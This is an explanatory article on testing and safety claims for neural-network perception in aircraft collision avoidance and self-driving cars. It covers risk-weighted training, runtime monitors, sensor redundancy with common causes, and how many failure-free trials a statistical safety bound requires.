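# Testing and safety guarantees for learned perception: why a safer design is not proof of safety

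## What does it mean for a learned perception system to be safe?

Learned perception uses a trained model, usually a neural network, to turn signals from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into an estimate of what is in the surroundings and where. Automated cars rely on it to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and some drones and light aircraft use it to find other aircraft. Engineers cannot write rules that separate every picture of a pedestrian from every picture of a lamp post, so they train a model on examples instead. This makes safety hard to establish, because nobody has a full description of what the model has learned or a full list of the scenes it will encounter.

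Avoiding other aircraft is a useful example. Since the 1990s, airliners have carried automatic collision avoidance systems that rely on a transponder on each aircraft to answer radio queries from the others. Gliders and ultralights may have no transponder (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). An automatic system must then look for them as a pilot would, and one way to do this is with a camera and a neural network. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, has described a product of this kind, PilotEye, from the Zurich company Daedalean. The aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is called the intruder.

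### From image to action and back

*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) describes the signal path in four steps. The camera produces an image $o$ of the true state $s$ of the two aircraft. The network $f$ turns the image into an estimate of the state, $\hat{s} = f(o)$. A controller $g$ uses the estimate to choose a manoeuvre, $u = g(\hat{s})$ (climb, descend or carry on). The aircraft then move to a new state $s'$, which depends partly on chance because nobody can predict exactly what the intruder will do. The camera takes its next image from there.

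In their aircraft example, the state had five components: whether an intruder is present, its relative altitude, its relative vertical speed, the previous manoeuvre, and the time left until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. The network had to detect the intruder, and its own aircraft then obtained the remaining facts by electronic interrogation. If the network detected nothing, the controller acted as if no intruder were present. The example is simplified, since a glider without a transponder would not reply, but it shows how much can depend on one yes-or-no output.

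Perception, controller and physical motion form a closed loop, in which each action changes what the sensors record next. When the aircraft climbs, an intruding aircraft that was visible against the sky can end up against fields and roads, where it is much harder to pick out. Missing the intruder in one image does no harm, however, if the network detects it in the next image in time. The same network can also be adequate on a slow drone that turns sharply but inadequate on a fast aircraft that needs another kilometre of warning. Whether a network is safe therefore depends on the controller, the aircraft and the traffic around it.

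### Training, testing and two kinds of error

To train a detector, engineers show it images in which the position of every object is known. The network outputs boxes around suspected objects, each with a confidence score. A loss function measures how far the output is from the known answer, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, to reduce the loss. The engineers then test the network on images they held back, because it can score well on its training images by memorising them. For *AVOIDDS*, Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) rendered 72,000 images of intruder aircraft in a flight simulator, trained a detector with 11.2 million parameters on 64,800 of them and kept 7,200 for the test.

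A detector can fail in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to detect an object that is present. A false alarm, or false positive, is a detection of something that is not there. Two ratios summarise them:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct detections}}{\text{correct detections} + \text{false alarms}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct detections}}{\text{correct detections} + \text{misses}}.$$

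Smyers and colleagues trained a detector with a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.907. Nearly everything it reported was a real aircraft, but it missed about one aircraft in eleven. Engineers can trade one error for the other by changing the confidence score at which a box counts as a detection.

Corso and colleagues assume that false alarms reduce efficiency but don't affect collision risk. That is reasonable in their simulation, but elsewhere false alarms can make a system less safe. According to Katz and colleagues, needless alerts distract pilots and lead them to distrust the system. A pilot who gets used to ignoring alerts will also ignore a real one. On a road, braking hard for an object that isn't there can cause a crash.

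### Why average accuracy does not measure danger

Recall gives every miss the same weight, but some misses are more dangerous than others. Corso and colleagues calculated, for each state, how much riskier it was to miss the intruding aircraft than to detect it. The difference was greatest when there was just enough time left to avoid a collision, and small when a collision was already unavoidable. A miss at long range may be harmless because many more images will follow. A run of misses is deadly if it lasts until there is no time left to manoeuvre, and such runs are likely because consecutive images of the same aircraft against the same background look much alike.

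Smyers and colleagues tested their detector in a simulated closed loop to see how much its recall helped prevent collisions. They generated 8,640 encounters that would all have ended in a near mid-air collision without evasive action. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other at the same time. With the detector and a controller in place, 14.3% of the encounters still ended in one.

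Distance probably explains part of this. Recall was 0.983 for intruders within 150 metres but 0.818 beyond 500 metres. In the simulated encounters the aircraft flew nearly head-on at 60 to 70 metres per second each, so 500 metres was only four or five seconds away, and the detector was most reliable when little time was left to act on a detection. Higher recall for an aircraft type did not come with fewer near-collisions either. Recall was 0.988 for the Boeing 737 and 0.897 for the much smaller King Air, yet their near-collision rates were 14.1% and 13.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. A second detector, trained on fewer and less varied images, had higher overall recall than the first, at 0.928, but 16.5% of its encounters ended in near-collisions.

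Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, simulated a car approaching a junction while its perception system missed one vehicle coming from the left, which then hit the car. Throughout the approach, the F1 score, a standard average of precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the system detected most of the other objects correctly. A score that weighted each miss by the likelihood and severity of a collision fell from 0.74 to 0.04. The misses came from a statistical sensor model that the researchers controlled, so the case shows only that a perception system can score well on accuracy and still be unsafe. In most of their scenarios, accuracy and safety rose and fell together.

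Researchers have nonetheless long ranked detectors by accuracy. When they wrote *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) knew of only one benchmark metric that accounted for how perception errors affect the vehicle's planned path. Ranking the entries in one public detection challenge by that metric would have changed their order significantly.

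### The conditions a system is meant for, and the ones it meets

No perception system works in all conditions, so developers state an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as certain roads, weather and speeds. For the camera network it might read "daylight, no fog, closing speeds below 150 metres per second". A developer can enforce some of these limits by grounding the aircraft when conditions fall outside them. It can't enforce others, such as a requirement that intruder aircraft stay above the horizon.

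Distribution shift is a difference between the data used in training or testing and what the system meets in use. For example, the second detector of Smyers and colleagues was trained only on images from the area around Palo Alto, California, taken in fair weather between 08:00 and 15:00. On a summary score that combines precision and recall across confidence thresholds, it reached 0.865 on test images from Palo Alto but 0.719 on images from Reno, Nevada. It scored 0.799 at midday and 0.657 in the late afternoon. Despite the lower scores, it still detected many aircraft in places it had never been trained on. A shift like this can happen well inside the design domain, because a domain that specifies "daylight" includes late afternoon in Reno even if nobody collected images under those conditions.

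### Verification, validation and certification

Verification is checking that a system or component meets its stated requirements. Validation is checking that a system meeting its requirements is in fact safe for its intended use. (Machine-learning engineers also call their held-back images a "validation set", which is a different and much weaker thing.)

*Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to let small drones avoid other aircraft using only cameras. It reports that the system's detector satisfies ASTM F3442, an industry standard for detect-and-avoid systems, and can track an intruder with 95% probability once the intruder spans 14 pixels. Engineers can verify that a system meets such requirements, but they need validation to find out whether meeting them keeps aircraft apart. In 5,466 of 6,000 simulated encounters with intruders below the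 horizon, the drone failed to keep its minimum distance. The detector could not hold a steady track against a fast-changing background.

Verification of learned perception is also incomplete, because there is no complete specification to check the system against. Hoss and colleagues illustrate this with pedestrians. No set of rules fully defines what a pedestrian looks like, which is why engineers used training examples instead.

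Certification is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that an applicant has shown the required evidence of safety. The process is well established for conventional collision avoidance. Industry and regulators agree on minimum performance standards, the authority tells manufacturers how to implement them, and it then approves installation on a specific type of aircraft. The rules for neural networks are still being developed. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was moving toward requirements for AI in particular domains. Daedalean was already going through the certification process. It had completed two of four audits, with EASA and the American regulator, the FAA, both taking part, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025). An applicant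 usually has to assemble a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a given use.

### Four claims that sound alike

Such an argument can rest on quite different kinds of statement:

1. The new design is safer than the old one.
2. No failure was found in these tests.
3. The failure rate is below a stated bound, with stated confidence.
4. No failure can occur, under stated assumptions.

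ViSafe's results are relevant to all four. Kapoor and colleagues tested it in 12,000 simulated encounters, half with the intruder above the horizon and half below, and in a few real flights. They compared it with the same flight plans without avoidance, in which the aircraft came closer than the minimum distance every time.

To show that a new design is **safer than before**, a developer has to run the old and new designs through the same encounters, count failures by the same definition, and use enough encounters to rule out luck. Aviation expresses the result as a risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. ViSafe broke the minimum distance in 6,071 of 12,000 simulated encounters, a ratio of about 0.5. It halved the risk but still failed in about half of the encounters, so a comparison does not establish how safe a system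 is in absolute terms. Corso and colleagues cut near-collisions by 37% by training the network to avoid the most dangerous misses, but they write that such methods "do not represent safety guarantees".

The claim that **no failure was found** requires only a clear definition of failure and an honest record of the tests. In six real flights with the intruder above the horizon, ViSafe kept its distance every time. In 6,000 simulated encounters of the same kinds, it failed 605 times, or about 10%. If the true failure rate in the air were also 10%, all six flights would still go well with probability $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$, so the clean flight record is consistent with a system that fails one time in ten.

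To claim a **bounded failure rate**, the developer needs a definition of failure, a number of trials fixed in advance, and encounters drawn at random from a distribution that matches real use. Six flights without a failure support an upper bound of 39% at 95% confidence, if the flights count as random draws at all. The 6,000 simulated encounters support a bound of about 11%, but it applies to real flights only as far as the simulator's encounters and images resemble real ones. Both bounds are far above the rates that aviation is used to. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours.

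"Safe" can mean that **no failure is possible**. Showing this takes a mathematical proof and evidence that its assumptions hold in the design domain. ViSafe's controller has such a proof. The controller computes a quantity $h$ from the distance between the aircraft and their closing speed, with $h$ negative while they are safely apart. At every step it picks the change of speed and heading closest to the planned one that satisfies $\dot{h} \le -\lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The closer $h$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may rise, so it never crosses zero. The proof assumes that the intruder holds a constant speed and heading, that it does not react to the ownship, that a permitted manoeuvre always exists, and that perception is accurate at every moment, with no missed detections. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption fails in the real world. The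 theorem is sound, but it covers only the controller and assumes that the camera network is accurate, which is the point in doubt.

A regulator has to decide whether to approve the system before it enters service, when there is little or no record of real use. Which of these four claims can a developer support by then?

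## What does safer design achieve, and what does it leave unproven?

"Safer than the old design" is the easiest of the four claims to support before deployment, because simulated encounters are enough to compare two designs. Corso and colleagues made such a comparison for the aircraft camera. They kept the controller fixed, accepted that any network would make some errors, and looked for a way to train one whose errors do the least harm. Their method, risk-driven design, estimates how much harm each possible error would cause later in the encounter and uses those estimates in training.

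### What an error costs

The calculation comes before the new network exists, so Corso and colleagues used an error model in its place. The model, $\pi_e(\epsilon \mid s)$, gives the probability that perception makes error $\epsilon$ when the true state is $s$. For the aircraft, $\epsilon$ is 1 if the network misses the intruder and 0 otherwise. To get the probabilities, they ran an ordinary detector on 10,000 simulated images and fitted its detection rate as a function of the intruder's relative altitude and the time left.

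An error model makes it possible to trace the consequences of any perception error. The controller acts on the wrong estimate, the aircraft move, and the perception system makes another error with the modelled probability, repeating until the encounter ends. This is a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Unusually, the perception error takes the place of the action here.

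Let $Z(s,\epsilon)$ be the total future cost if error $\epsilon$ occurs now in state $s$. It is random because later errors and movements are random. In the aircraft example, the cost arises only at the end, when the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. It equals 150 minus their vertical distance in metres, so it is 150 for a direct hit and 0 for a pass at 150 metres.

The average of $Z$ would be a natural measure of risk if the error model were accurate. But the model describes a network that nobody has trained yet, so Corso and colleagues chose a more cautious measure that is common in finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level $\alpha$, it is the average of the worst $1-\alpha$ share of outcomes. Suppose that 100 equally likely futures include 90 with cost 0, eight with cost 50 and two with cost 150. The plain average is 7, but the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.9$ is the average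 of the worst ten, which is 70. At $\alpha = 0$ the CVaR equals the plain average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it approaches the worst possible outcome. The risk function is

$$\rho_\alpha(s,\epsilon) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[Z(s,\epsilon)\big].$$

The method works backwards in time from the last moment of the encounter, when the vertical distance determines the cost. One second earlier, each combination of state and error determines which manoeuvre the controller picks and the probability of each next state, which together give the distribution of costs. Repeating this step covers the whole encounter. The method needs a finite grid of states, here 41 relative altitudes, 21 vertical speeds and 42 time steps, and one ordinary processor finished the computation in under ten seconds.

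### Two ways to use the risk function

Corso and colleagues added a second term to the ordinary loss function $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(s,\hat{s}) = \mathcal{L}(s,\hat{s}) + \lambda\,\rho_\alpha(s,\hat{s}-s),$$

where $\hat{s}-s$ is the error and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much the risk counts. Their simplest example is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright using images from a camera. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to the right. If the network estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes the pendulum back. If it estimates 0, the motor does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. The two errors are the same size, so a squared-error loss penalises them equally, while the risk term penalises the estimate of 0 more heavily.

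A detector needs a small adjustment, because a yes-or-no output gives the optimisation procedure no slope to follow. The detector's confidence $\hat{p}$ that an aircraft is present does vary smoothly, so the risk term becomes

$$\hat{p}\,\rho_\alpha(s,0) + (1-\hat{p})\,\rho_\alpha(s,1).$$

If a detection has risk 20 and a miss has risk 120, raising the confidence from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the term by 10. If a collision is already unavoidable, the two risks are equal, so changing the confidence does not affect the term.

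The risk function can also guide the choice of training images. Each state gets the weight

$$w_\alpha(s) = \max_{\epsilon}\,\rho_\alpha(s,\epsilon) - \rho_\alpha(s,0),$$

which is the risk of the worst error minus the risk of no error. To build the training set, Corso and colleagues drew random states and kept each one with a probability proportional to its weight. The result contains many images from the moments when a detection can still prevent a collision, and few from the rest.

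### What the experiments found

The pendulum score was the number of time steps before the pendulum tipped beyond 45 degrees, up to a maximum of 500, averaged over five training runs. With 10,000 training images, the new loss raised the mean from 234 to 492. With only 50 images, choosing them uniformly gave a mean of 152, while choosing them by risk gave 500 in every run.

Both of these results are the best from five settings of $\alpha$. With the new loss, scores were between 473 and 492 at four settings and 391 at the fifth. Risk-chosen data gave less consistent results, with means from 273 to 500 and standard errors of up to 102 steps. Too much caution also hurts, because if the calculation assumes the worst at every step, failure appears unavoidable everywhere and perceiving any state accurately appears to make no difference.

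For the aircraft, Corso and colleagues trained detectors in four ways, three times each, and tested them in 1,000 simulated encounters. Without avoidance, every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision, defined here as passing within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally. The new loss alone helped slightly. Risk-chosen data cut near-collisions by 33%, and the two techniques together cut them by 37%. On a separate set of images, recall rose only from 0.38 to 0.39 and precision from 0.78 to 0.79, so the safety gain did not come from raising more false alarms. The detector missed about as many aircraft as before, but fewer of those it needed to detect to avoid a near-collision.

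Most of the gain came from the choice of data, and part of that gain may have come from training on encounters similar to those in the test, rather than from the risk weights. The baseline images placed the intruder anywhere in the camera's view. For the risk-chosen images, the researchers drew speeds of 45 to 55 metres per second and relative headings of 120 to 240 degrees, the same ranges they used to generate the test encounters. The new training set would therefore have resembled the test more closely even without the risk weights. The experiment did not include a detector trained on the same geometry without the weights, which would have separated the two effects.

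### Why a 37% cut is not a guarantee

The 37% reduction in near-collisions is relative. It could mean a drop from 100 to 63 per 1,000 encounters, or from 500 to 315. A regulator would want to know the actual rates and how often such encounters happen in real traffic.

The 37% reduction in risk is also small by the standards of aviation safety. It would take five such reductions in a row to cut the risk tenfold. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS, the transponder-based system on airliners, cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when only one of the two aircraft had it. The TCAS figure gives an idea of how much earlier systems reduced risk, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The TCAS figure is relative to having no avoidance system, whereas the 37% comes from comparing two versions of a camera detector.

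The accuracy of the risk function also depends on the accuracy of the error model. The model draws a new error at every step, with a probability that depends only on the current state. If it gives a 50% chance of a miss in each image, ten misses in a row have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. But if a cluttered background causes the misses, ten in a row may be nearly as likely as one. A higher $\alpha$ adds some caution, but the method provides no way to determine how much is enough. Corso and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They assume that perception treats each observation separately, which excludes systems that filter their estimates over time, as established collision avoidance systems do.

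The grid needs about 36,000 combinations of altitude, vertical speed and time for one intruder. Two intruders with their own values would need more than a billion, and a busy junction has far more than two road users. Corso and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with a learned approximation, but this would add another source of error. The risks also apply only to one particular controller. If a later software update makes the aircraft turn instead of climb, different misses may be dangerous.

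Finally, the test covered only a small part of what an aircraft would meet. The images came from a flight simulator, with both aircraft near one airport in California. The only intruder flew straight and nearly head-on at constant speed. Because false alarms were assumed to be harmless, the test also left out the risk of a needless climb into the path of a third aircraft. Any of these limits could make the real benefit smaller or larger than 37%. Corso and colleagues call for further testing and safety validation before anyone deploys a system designed this way.

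### What later work has changed

Later research has removed some of these limits, usually by accepting others. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does without the error model, the grid and the controller. Its loss function for road vehicles scores how well a predicted box overlaps the real object, giving more weight to the parts of the object nearest the car. The loss is therefore higher when a box places the back of a truck too far away than when it places it too close. With this loss added to SparseDrive, a network that goes from camera images to a planned path, the average collision rate over ten training runs fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while the average standard detection score fell from 52.4 to 51.5.

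That is a cut of about 30%, similar to the aircraft result, from a much simpler rule. But the rule assumes that nearer parts are always more critical, and it does not account for speed or an object's direction of motion. The test also compared planned paths with recordings of ordinary driving, so it was not closed-loop.

Another study of the same planner shows how much the choice of test matters. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) ran the released version of SparseDrive in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator in which other vehicles are on a collision course with the car. SparseDrive crashed in 28.0% of cases, about 250 times the rate on ordinary recordings. Neither number is the collision rate of a car on a real road, because the recordings contain almost no dangerous moments and the simulated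 scenes are nearly all dangerous.

Seyam and colleagues then used risk-chosen data to train the planner. They searched for movements of another vehicle that would make the planner crash, discarded the scenes in which no escape was possible, and turned 50 of the rest into realistic video. Training on those scenes lowered SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2%, and that of a second planner, DiffusionDrive, from 37.5% to 19.2%. DiffusionDrive's rate fell by 18.3 percentage points after training on its own scenes, but by only 6.7 points after training on SparseDrive's, which supports the worry that a risk function made for one controller will not suit another.

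In simulator tests, DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, so better perception would have done little to prevent those crashes. The proportion depends on the test, since the simulator puts a nearby vehicle in plain view, but it is a reason not to treat detection as the only weak point.

A more accurate detector can make a car less safe in some situations. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) examined the effect of switching from a lightweight detector to a stronger one. With one published planner, the switch lowered the total safety loss by 9.8%, but it raised the loss in 44% of the states where the loss changed. One possible reason is that the detector's and planner's errors can cancel out. A planner that brakes slightly late may be safer with a detector that places objects slightly too close.

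*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantity related to the weight $w_\alpha(s)$ while the car is driving. The system first runs a fast detector on a low-resolution image. It then inserts an imaginary object at many locations and checks whether the planner would act differently. It runs a high-resolution detector only on the regions where the planner would, and on the detections that the current action depends on. On three driving datasets, this gave the same action as running the high-resolution detector on the whole image in about 98% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels.

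Pham and colleagues also prove that, for certain planners, their system always chooses the same action as the full high-resolution detector, provided that detection in a cropped region matches detection in the whole image and that the crops cover every region that matters. Real images meet those conditions only approximately, and the system does not check them as it runs. Even if the conditions held, the theorem would guarantee only that the system agrees with another neural network. If the high-resolution detector misses a child at the kerb, the car does not brake, even though the guarantee still holds.

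There has been clear progress on one limit, the use of simulated images. Kapoor and colleagues flew their camera-based system against real aircraft at closing speeds of up to 40 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour). In the encounters that Corso and colleagues simulated, the aircraft closed at roughly 100 metres per second, which leaves much less time to act. None of these projects produced a bound on how often the whole system would fail in use.

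### Monitors that reject doubtful images

If training can't remove every dangerous error, a system can try to notice errors as they happen. A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches the system in use and triggers a fallback when something looks wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

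- A design-domain monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it was inside the approach region for which the engineers had designed the system.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor compared the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the training images.
- A model monitor compared the network's internal signals with those it had produced during correct detections.

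The test used 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of them, by a strict standard of how closely the predicted box had to match the runway. With all three monitors, only 10.5% of the images contained an error that none of them caught. But the monitors also rejected another 31.1% of the images, on which the network had been right.

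The halving of errors is less impressive than it looks, because the monitors rejected so many images. The last column below shows the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, calculated by dividing the number of errors that got through by the number of accepted images.

| Monitor | Images with an undetected error | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
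| Design domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected about 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have brought undetected errors down to 12%, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the design-domain monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the approach region whether or not the network gets them right. A landing system also receives many images and can sometimes wait for the next one. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the system would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

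The unfamiliar-input monitor did better when the researchers degraded the images. It rejected every image with medium or heavy out-of-focus blur. But it caught only about a sixth of the errors under medium frosted-glass blur, which apparently left the four image properties it measures close to normal. Such a monitor responds only to the properties its designers chose to measure, so it can miss images that are unusual in other ways.

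Looking for unfamiliar images has a more basic problem, because networks also fail on familiar ones. A detector can easily miss a partly hidden pedestrian on an ordinary street. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) therefore trained a monitor to predict whether the detector has missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with a representation of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and raises an alarm when the two are inconsistent.

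On everyday photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs barely improved on the detector alone, reaching 65.1% to 65.5%. The new monitor had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on examples of misses, while the standard methods were trained only on successes. But a simpler monitor that also learned from misses reached just 69.1%, so most of the gain still came from the new monitor's design.

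The improvement was smaller in photographs with rain, snow or fog, where the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Even in normal conditions, the detector missed about one person in six in the images that the monitor passed as safe. When the monitor rejects an image, it reports only that the detector may have missed someone, and another part of the system has to act on that.

Some monitors use information beyond a single image. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) built one for a self-parking car. They started with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and traced its causes back to measurable conditions such as fog, rain, lighting and speed. A probabilistic network combines current measurements of those conditions with evidence about the model and its data to continuously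 estimate how far the detector can be trusted. The monitor is therefore based on hazards rather than image statistics, although its estimate depends on the engineers having identified the right causes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that monitors should check for gradual changes across many inputs, which may require the developer to revise both the model and the safety case.

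### What the system does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if there is a safe action to take. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. Before each command, a monitor predicts where the car will be over the next few steps. If any predicted state is unsafe, a simple fallback controller takes over, keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. The main attraction is that engineers can analyse such a controller much more thoroughly than a neural network. But slowing down is not always possible or safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a car that brakes sharply on a motorway may create a danger behind it.

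The prediction also depends on detecting what is on the road. If the camera has missed a stationary lorry, the car's predicted path looks clear, the monitor approves the command, and the fallback never starts. Even if something else triggers the fallback, the car stays in its lane and continues towards the lorry at a lower speed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related fields, makes the general point that a fault in shared sensing, models or timing can defeat both the check on a command and the fallback.

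A car can also keep driving but assume the worst case that fits the evidence. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tried this in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, using a simulated car that follows another vehicle and stays in its lane. They trained a network on 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states to infer, from an observation, a set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in the set. If fog means the next car could be anywhere from 20 to 35 metres away, the controller drives as if it were 20 metres away.

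The car provably stays safe as long as the true state is always in the set. The proof requires a measure of risk under which any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. In 54 test scenarios, many in heavy rain or fog, the car was safe every time with perfect perception but failed in 45 with its real perception network. The correction prevented 33 of the 45 failures and lengthened those trips by only 2.8% on average.

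In the other 12, the true state had fallen outside the set, so the theorem did not apply. The proof is valid, and the method clearly helped, but the proof assumes that the set contains the true state, which was true 91.2% of the time on test data. Miao and colleagues note that any method that learns the set from data will face the same problem.

A safeguard with no mathematical proof behind it can also improve a complete driving system. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) kept an existing camera-based network frozen, retrained the part that plans the path so that it stays on the road, and added a layer that responds more strongly to surrounding vehicles. In 3,625 simulated scenes, these changes more than halved the number with an incident. Each scene lasted five seconds, and the result again compares the system with an earlier design.

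### Redundant sensors and shared causes

The most familiar way to compensate for an unreliable component is to add another. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 object in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects something. If the misses are independent, both sensors would miss the same object with probability $0.001 \times 0.001$, or 1 in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both at once. Write $p$ for the miss rate of each sensor and $\beta$ for the share of misses with a common cause. Then

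$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.0001 + 0.00000081,$$

or about 1 in 10,000. The result is a hundred times worse than the independent calculation, and almost all of it comes from the common cause. Improving the sensors in other respects hardly helps. If engineers cut the independent misses of both sensors by a factor of ten, the joint rate stays at about 1 in 10,000. A third sensor that shares the same weakness leaves it there too. To get down to about 2 in a million, they would have to bring the shared portion from a tenth to a thousandth.

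The common cause can be a condition that is hard for both sensors, rather than a fault. Suppose both sensors are perfect in 99% of conditions, but in the remaining 1%, say very heavy rain, each misses one object in ten. Each still misses 1 in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses in the rain are independent, both miss an object with probability $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, which is again 1 in 10,000.

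Real sensors share weaknesses of this kind. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of stationary objects, which radar and lidar algorithms can both have trouble separating from the background, so both may miss the same parked vehicle. Using sensors that work on different physical principles reduces these shared weaknesses but does not eliminate them.

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that strong light can also overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same moment, which significantly increased safety violations in its tests. A shifted or tilted camera rarely led to a violation because the lidar compensated for it. But a shifted or tilted lidar was among the faults most likely to cause one, so the camera could not fully replace the lidar.

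Some common causes arise after the sensors have collected their data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that delays or freezes data before the system combines the signals, and calibration errors that misplace one sensor's objects relative to another's. With a calibration error, each sensor looks healthy on its own, so only a separate check of how the sensors line up would reveal the problem.

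A monitor and the network it watches are also a redundant pair, so the same arithmetic applies. In the experiments of Dario and colleagues, the model monitor caught about 20% of the network's errors on normal images. Under the heaviest image noise, the network was wrong 82% of the time and the monitor caught only 6% of the errors. The monitor relied on the network's internal signals, so the noise that disrupted the network also disrupted the monitor. The unfamiliar-input monitor used only the image and rejected every one of those noisy images, which suggests that independence from the network mattered more here than sophistication.

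Redundancy can also increase false alarms. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an object will brake for the false alarms of both. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm in 1% of scenes, the car brakes for nothing in about 2%. Requiring both sensors to agree would nearly eliminate these alarms, but then a miss by either one could cause a crash. Most systems combine the signals in more complicated ways, which makes the combined miss rate even harder to calculate from the separate ones.

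A developer who wants credit for redundancy therefore has to measure how often the sensors miss the same object. Comparing the sensors' outputs reveals only the objects that one detected and the other missed. If both miss a pedestrian, their outputs match and the comparison shows no error. Finding these joint misses requires a separate reference, such as human labels or a better sensor on a test vehicle. It also requires many scenes, because at a joint miss rate of one in a million, a developer would find on average one case per million labelled objects.

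## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?

As with a pair of sensors, a developer has to run a whole system a great many times to bound its failure rate. Simple arithmetic shows that even a test with no failures can establish very little.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every trial fails with the same probability $p$ and that the trials are independent. A trial can be an encounter, a mile or an hour of flight. The probability of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the developer needs enough trials that a system with failure rate $p$ would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

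$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

Corso and colleagues used 1,000 simulated encounters to test their aircraft detectors. If a detector had completed all of them without a near-collision, the bound on its failure rate would have been $3/1000$, or 0.3%. A system that fails about once in every 330 encounters could still produce that result one time in twenty.

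The 95% means that an unsafe system would rarely pass the test, which is different from a 95% probability that this particular system is safe. To calculate the probability that the system is safe, an assessor also has to estimate how likely it was to be safe before the test began.

The test also fails many systems that meet the claim. A system whose true failure rate is exactly $p$ has only a 5% chance of passing. The chance is 22% if the true rate is half of $p$, and 74% if it is a tenth of $p$. A developer who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs a system several times safer than the claim. Planning from the start to tolerate one failure gives such a system a better chance, but it raises the number of trials from $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$.

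### How many miles a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

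Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, with no deaths. The same formula gives an upper bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 200 times the human rate.

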